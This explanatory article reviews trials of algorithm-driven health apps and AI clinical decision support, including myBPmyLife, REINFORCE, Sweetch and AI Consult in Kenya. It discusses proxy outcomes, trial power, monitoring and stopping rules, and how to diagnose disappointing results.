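The myBPmyLife study combined the two designs. It enrolled 602 adults with high blood pressure in Michigan for six months. Everyone got a smartwatch and a home blood pressure monitor, and 298 people also got an app for setting goals and seeing their progress. At four moments a day, the app had a 12.5% chance of sending them a message about physical activity and a 12.5% chance of sending one about salty food. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium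 Intake*, analysed 187,517 of these decisions and set the results beside those of the whole trial:

| Link | Type of comparison | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary notification to app use within an hour | Micro-randomised | Up 95.5% (81% to 110%) |
| Dietary notification to low-sodium choices within 24 hours | Micro-randomised | Ratio 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) |
| Activity notification to steps within an hour | Micro-randomised | Ratio 1.01 (0.98 to 1.04) |
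| App and notifications to daily steps | Ordinary | Up 489 (22 to 956) |
| App and notifications to daily sodium | Ordinary | Down 285 mg (108 to 462) |
| App and notifications to systolic blood pressure | Ordinary | No greater fall than in the control group |

The dietary notifications in myBPmyLife encouraged people to look up less salty food in the app. Searches for low-sodium food more than doubled, but the number of low-sodium choices people recorded didn't rise. This matters for LowSalt4Life 2, which rewards its algorithm when someone opens the app soon after a notification. The myBPmyLife dietary notifications would have scored very well on that reward. LowSalt4Life 2 sends its messages when people arrive at a shop or restaurant, which may be a better moment, but its own trial has to confirm that.

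The activity notifications directly added very few steps. People averaged 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, so even a 4% gain, the top of the confidence interval, is only about 18 steps. Because people were assigned roughly one activity notification every two days, walks taken within an hour of a notification can explain only about 9 of the package's 489 extra daily steps. Notifications seemed to work slightly better for people who were less active at the start (a 4% gain), but this was one of several exploratory comparisons and could easily be chance.

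Golbus and colleagues suggest two ways the package could have worked when the notifications apparently didn't. Using the app, with its goals and feedback, may have changed people's behaviour regardless of the notifications' content. Or the notifications may have had effects that the short-term measures didn't capture. People might have walked later in the day, made better choices without recording them, or slowly learned which foods are salty.

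Failure to record seems the least likely of these, because people opened the app far more often after a dietary notification and so had more chances to record a choice. The trial can't distinguish between the other possibilities, because nobody had the app without the notifications.

Blood pressure is the outcome that matters most, and the small changes in sodium intake and steps largely explain the result. Trials of salt reduction suggest that cutting sodium by 1,000 mg a day lowers systolic pressure by roughly 2.5 mmHg in people with high blood pressure. At that rate, a cut of 285 mg would lower it by about 0.7 mmHg, and 489 extra steps would probably add little. If changes in pressure had a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, a trial with 300 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 2.7 mmHg or more. The app therefore changed people's diets too little for myBPmyLife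 to show whether eating less salt lowers blood pressure.

The participants also had limited room to improve, because they already walked 7,408 steps a day on average and their blood pressure was only mildly raised. The control group, too, received the watch and monitor, along with instructions for installing ordinary diet and exercise apps, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *improving blood pressure control through the mybpmylife mhealth application*.

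### REINFORCE

Most trials of such systems test fewer links than this. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE, a trial at a Boston hospital that tested whether a learning algorithm could get people with type 2 diabetes to take their tablets. All 60 participants got electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their tablets, and 29 of them also got a daily text message for six months. A contextual bandit chose what each message contained, such as whether to stress the benefits of the tablets or the dangers of missing them. Its reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the bottles had recorded.

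People who got the messages took 74.3% of their doses, and the others took 67.7%. Adjusting for differences between the groups was reasonable, but it doubled the gap to 13.6 percentage points (1.7 to 27.1). The standard deviations imply a confidence interval of about −9 to +22 points for the unadjusted gap. Lauffenburger and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points and got about 30, so the trial was much too small to answer the question.

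The bottle readings supplied both the reward and the trial's main result. Earlier research suggests that these readings closely match pill-taking, but a daily message based on them might also teach some people to open the bottle without taking the pill. A blood sugar test would have provided an independent check, but the published results don't include one. Lauffenburger and colleagues call for trials with long-term clinical outcomes. The trial also had no group receiving untailored messages, so the learning might not have contributed to the benefit.

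The trial also shows why the micro-randomised design is useful. People took 90.7% of their doses on days when the message told them how many days they had taken their tablets in the past week, compared with about 76% on days with most other ingredients. The feedback may not have caused this difference, because the algorithm chose who got which message and may have sent feedback mainly to people who were already doing well.

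### Coaching for blood pressure

In a 2020 trial, Stephen Persell and colleagues tested whether a conversational AI coaching app lowered blood pressure. They randomised 333 people with uncontrolled high blood pressure to the coach or to a simple tracking app, and gave everyone a home monitor. The coach's algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can't tell exactly what they optimise. Healio's *Coaching app similar to tracking app for hypertension control* (2020) reports that over six months, systolic pressure fell from 140.6 to 132.3 mmHg with the coach and from 141.8 to 135.0 mmHg with the tracking app.

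Blood pressure fell by 8.3 mmHg among people using the coach, but most of that fall also happened in the comparison group. Without that group, the coach would have got credit for all of it. People join such trials when their readings are high, so some fall was likely anyway, and measuring blood pressure at home may also have helped both groups. Golbus and colleagues describe a larger trial, BP Home, in which pressure fell by more than 10 mmHg both with and without a connected app. Researchers still run trials without a comparison group. Leitner's *The Effect of an AI-Based, Autonomous, Digital Health Intervention* tested an AI blood pressure coach this way.

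*Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, a review, reports that the adjusted difference in blood pressure in Persell's trial was 2.0 mmHg in the coach's favour, with an interval from 4.9 mmHg in its favour to 0.8 mmHg against it. This result is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none. The coached group became more confident about controlling their blood pressure, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, so the coach would have looked successful if the trial had measured only confidence.

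Other lifestyle programmes have sometimes done better. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of digital interventions targeting lifestyle factors* found a significant benefit in four of the eight studies that compared changes in systolic pressure between a digital programme and a control group.

### Diabetes prevention

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2025, Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues tested whether an AI system could replace a human coach. They referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes either to an automated app called Sweetch or to an established programme with human coaches. Sweetch uses reinforcement learning to choose its notifications, with rewards and penalties based on users' behaviour.

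*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) reports an outcome measured separately from the app's data. Trained staff weighed participants and tested their HbA1c, and wrist monitors recorded their activity. Participants met the outcome if, after 12 months, they had kept their HbA1c below 6.5% and done one of three things: lost 5% of their weight, lost 4% while exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points.

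*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports almost identical success rates, 31.7% with the app and 31.9% with human coaches. This was a *noninferiority* trial, designed to show that the new treatment isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. Based on the one-sided confidence limit, the app's success rate is at most 8.2 percentage points lower. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that more people started the automated programme than the human-coached one (93.4% against 82.7%), and more finished it (63.9% against 50.3%).

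Matching a human coach is a good result if the coaching works. Earlier trials showed that intensive coaching can prevent diabetes, but half the people referred to coaches in this trial didn't finish. The trial also had no comparison group without a programme, and some participants would have met the HbA1c target through ordinary fluctuation, since a change of 0.2 points is small. The trial therefore gives good evidence that referring people to the app works about as well as referring them to a coach, but weaker evidence about how much either helps.

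It is even weaker evidence about the learning algorithm. Lalani and colleagues found that people who opened the app on more than 175 days had 2.6 times the odds of success of those who used it least. But motivated people may both use an app more and lose more weight, and people who are losing weight may enjoy opening it. Half of those surveyed said the digital scale had helped them, while only 29% said the same of the notifications, the main thing the AI personalises.

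### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check the work of clinical officers, who have three years of medical training plus an internship and treat most of its patients. The tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda adjusted the model's instructions and the alert thresholds to catch serious mistakes without interrupting so often that staff would ignore the alerts. It didn't train the model on patients' recoveries.

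*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with the tool. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

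Judging care from notes is difficult because the tool also improves the notes. It warns officers about missing information, and the largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in taking the patient's history. For some of those errors, the officer may have asked the question but not written it down.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, used a harder test. It randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the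 difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI group.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports the better decisions in its headline but mentions only in the text that patient outcomes were unchanged. Both statements are accurate, but a patient would probably want the headline to report the outcomes instead.

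The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. When 98% of patients recover anyway, improvements are hard to detect. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more after accounting for the similarity between patients of the same officer. Counting treatment failures within 14 days could also easily miss benefits that take longer to appear. For example, a clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

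Expert reviewers rated 92% of a sample of red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of them. Bad advice therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and a newer one might give better advice. The trial also found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure, which are closer to what happens to patients than a reviewer's opinion of the notes.

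Better ways to judge care don't depend on how thoroughly someone writes up a visit. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested care this way at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then assessed the workers' plans without knowing which ones had AI help. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

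### A test plan for the walking app

The developers of the walking app could avoid most of these problems by randomising people to three groups. Everyone would get a tracker and a blood pressure cuff. One group would get nothing else, another would also get the app without notifications, and the last would also get the app with notifications chosen by the algorithm. Micro-randomisation within the last group would show the effects of individual notifications. With a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the developers would need about 250 people per group to detect a difference of 3 mmHg, and about 2,260 to detect 1 mmHg. If they expect only the smaller effect and can't afford the larger trial, a null result from the smaller one would be only weak evidence that the app doesn't work.

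The algorithm should never train on the measurement used to judge whether the trial has succeeded. It could train on steps, while the blood pressure cuffs send readings from a predetermined week directly to an independent statistician. If the developers want it to train on home blood pressure, clinic staff could take the final readings with a different device.

All the results above come from periods when the systems were still in use, so they can't show whether people had formed habits. To test this, the developers could switch off the notifications after six months for a random half of the people receiving them, then measure everyone again two months later. If exercise drops only in the half without notifications, people still need them. If both halves keep exercising more than the comparison group, the developers can reasonably stop the notifications.

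The outcome statement requires people who live alone to gain no less than others, so the plan has to name that comparison in advance. It should test whether the app's effect differs between the two groups. A significant benefit in one group but not the other doesn't show that the effect differs, because the smaller group may have too few people to detect a benefit. The plan should also keep the number of comparisons small, because even if the app works equally well for everyone, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. REINFORCE still gives a reason to compare groups, since its benefit appeared among people with an HbA1c below 9%, with no clear benefit for those with higher blood sugar, who may have needed stronger treatment as well as reminders.

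### Live monitoring and stopping rules

A trial can also fail because the software doesn't do what its designers think it does. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, describe how they watched for this in Oralytics and in MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults use less cannabis. They sorted possible faults by severity:

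- *Red* faults harm participants' experience or ruin the data, for example by sending someone far too many prompts.
- *Yellow* faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, for example when it can't get recent data.
- *Green* faults need a written record so that analysts can allow for them later.

The teams had prepared fallbacks for many faults. Each morning, Oralytics saved a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days on every participant's phone, so people still got prompts the two times the algorithm crashed. If the algorithm couldn't build a schedule, the system had a 50% chance of sending each prompt. The algorithm did not learn from data that arrived damaged.

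Some of the faults would have been hard to spot from the final results. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed several fraudulent participants, but nobody updated the algorithm to reflect this, and it then gave some people the treatment decisions meant for others. The team fixed the error within a day. If it had continued, the results might have suggested that personalisation doesn't work, even though nobody was receiving personalised treatment.

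These checks protect the software and the data, but the walking app also needs health rules, which the developers should write before anyone sees a result. A dangerously high reading should trigger a call from a clinician, whatever the algorithm is doing. An independent committee should compare blood pressure between the groups at set dates and stop the trial if the app appears to be doing harm. The committee should apply a stricter standard to stopping early for success. If it looks five times and uses the usual 5% threshold each time, an app that does nothing has about a 14% chance of crossing it at least once. Rising step counts should never be a reason to stop early, since the trial is testing whether steps are a good guide.

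Monitoring has to continue after launch because the product will change. Sweetch's manufacturer could update the app even during the diabetes trial. The developers of the walking app could keep a small, randomly chosen share of new users on the tracker and cuff alone for six months, and repeat this after each major update. They would then notice if steps kept rising but the difference in blood pressure between the groups disappeared.

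### What a pattern of results points to

When a trial disappoints, the developers need to know what to repair. The combination of results usually narrows it down:

| Pattern | Likely problem | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts don't change the proxy | Weak prompts, or prompts that never arrived | Delivery logs, then a longer time window |
| The proxy improves a lot but the outcome clearly doesn't | Bad proxy | Whether the system affects the outcome by another route |
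| The proxy improves slightly and the outcome result is uncertain | Weak intervention | Whether the trial could have detected so small a benefit |
| Ratings improve but an independent measure doesn't | Poor measure | Whether the system changes how people answer or what they record |
| The outcome improves equally in both groups | Natural change, or help that both groups received | A comparison group that gets less |
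| The outcome improves but the proxy doesn't | Incomplete proxy | Which other change produced the benefit |

The developers can tell a bad proxy from a weak intervention by comparing the measured change in blood pressure with the change predicted from the proxy. Suppose earlier trials suggest that 1,000 extra steps a day lower systolic pressure by 1 mmHg, and the app adds 2,000 steps, so the predicted fall is 2 mmHg. If the confidence interval for the measured change runs from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 1.5, the prediction was wrong and the developers should stop training on steps. If it runs from a fall of 3 to a rise of 1, the prediction may still be right, and they need a larger trial or an app that adds more steps.

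One trial can contain several of these patterns. In myBPmyLife, app openings seem to have been a bad proxy for food choices, and the intervention also looks weak because it cut sodium only modestly. The Kenyan trials at least partly fit the pattern of a poor measure, because the notes improved much more clearly than the patients did. A developer who saw only the final null result in each case might respond by training the algorithm more, which would probably have produced more app openings in myBPmyLife and tidier notes in Kenya.
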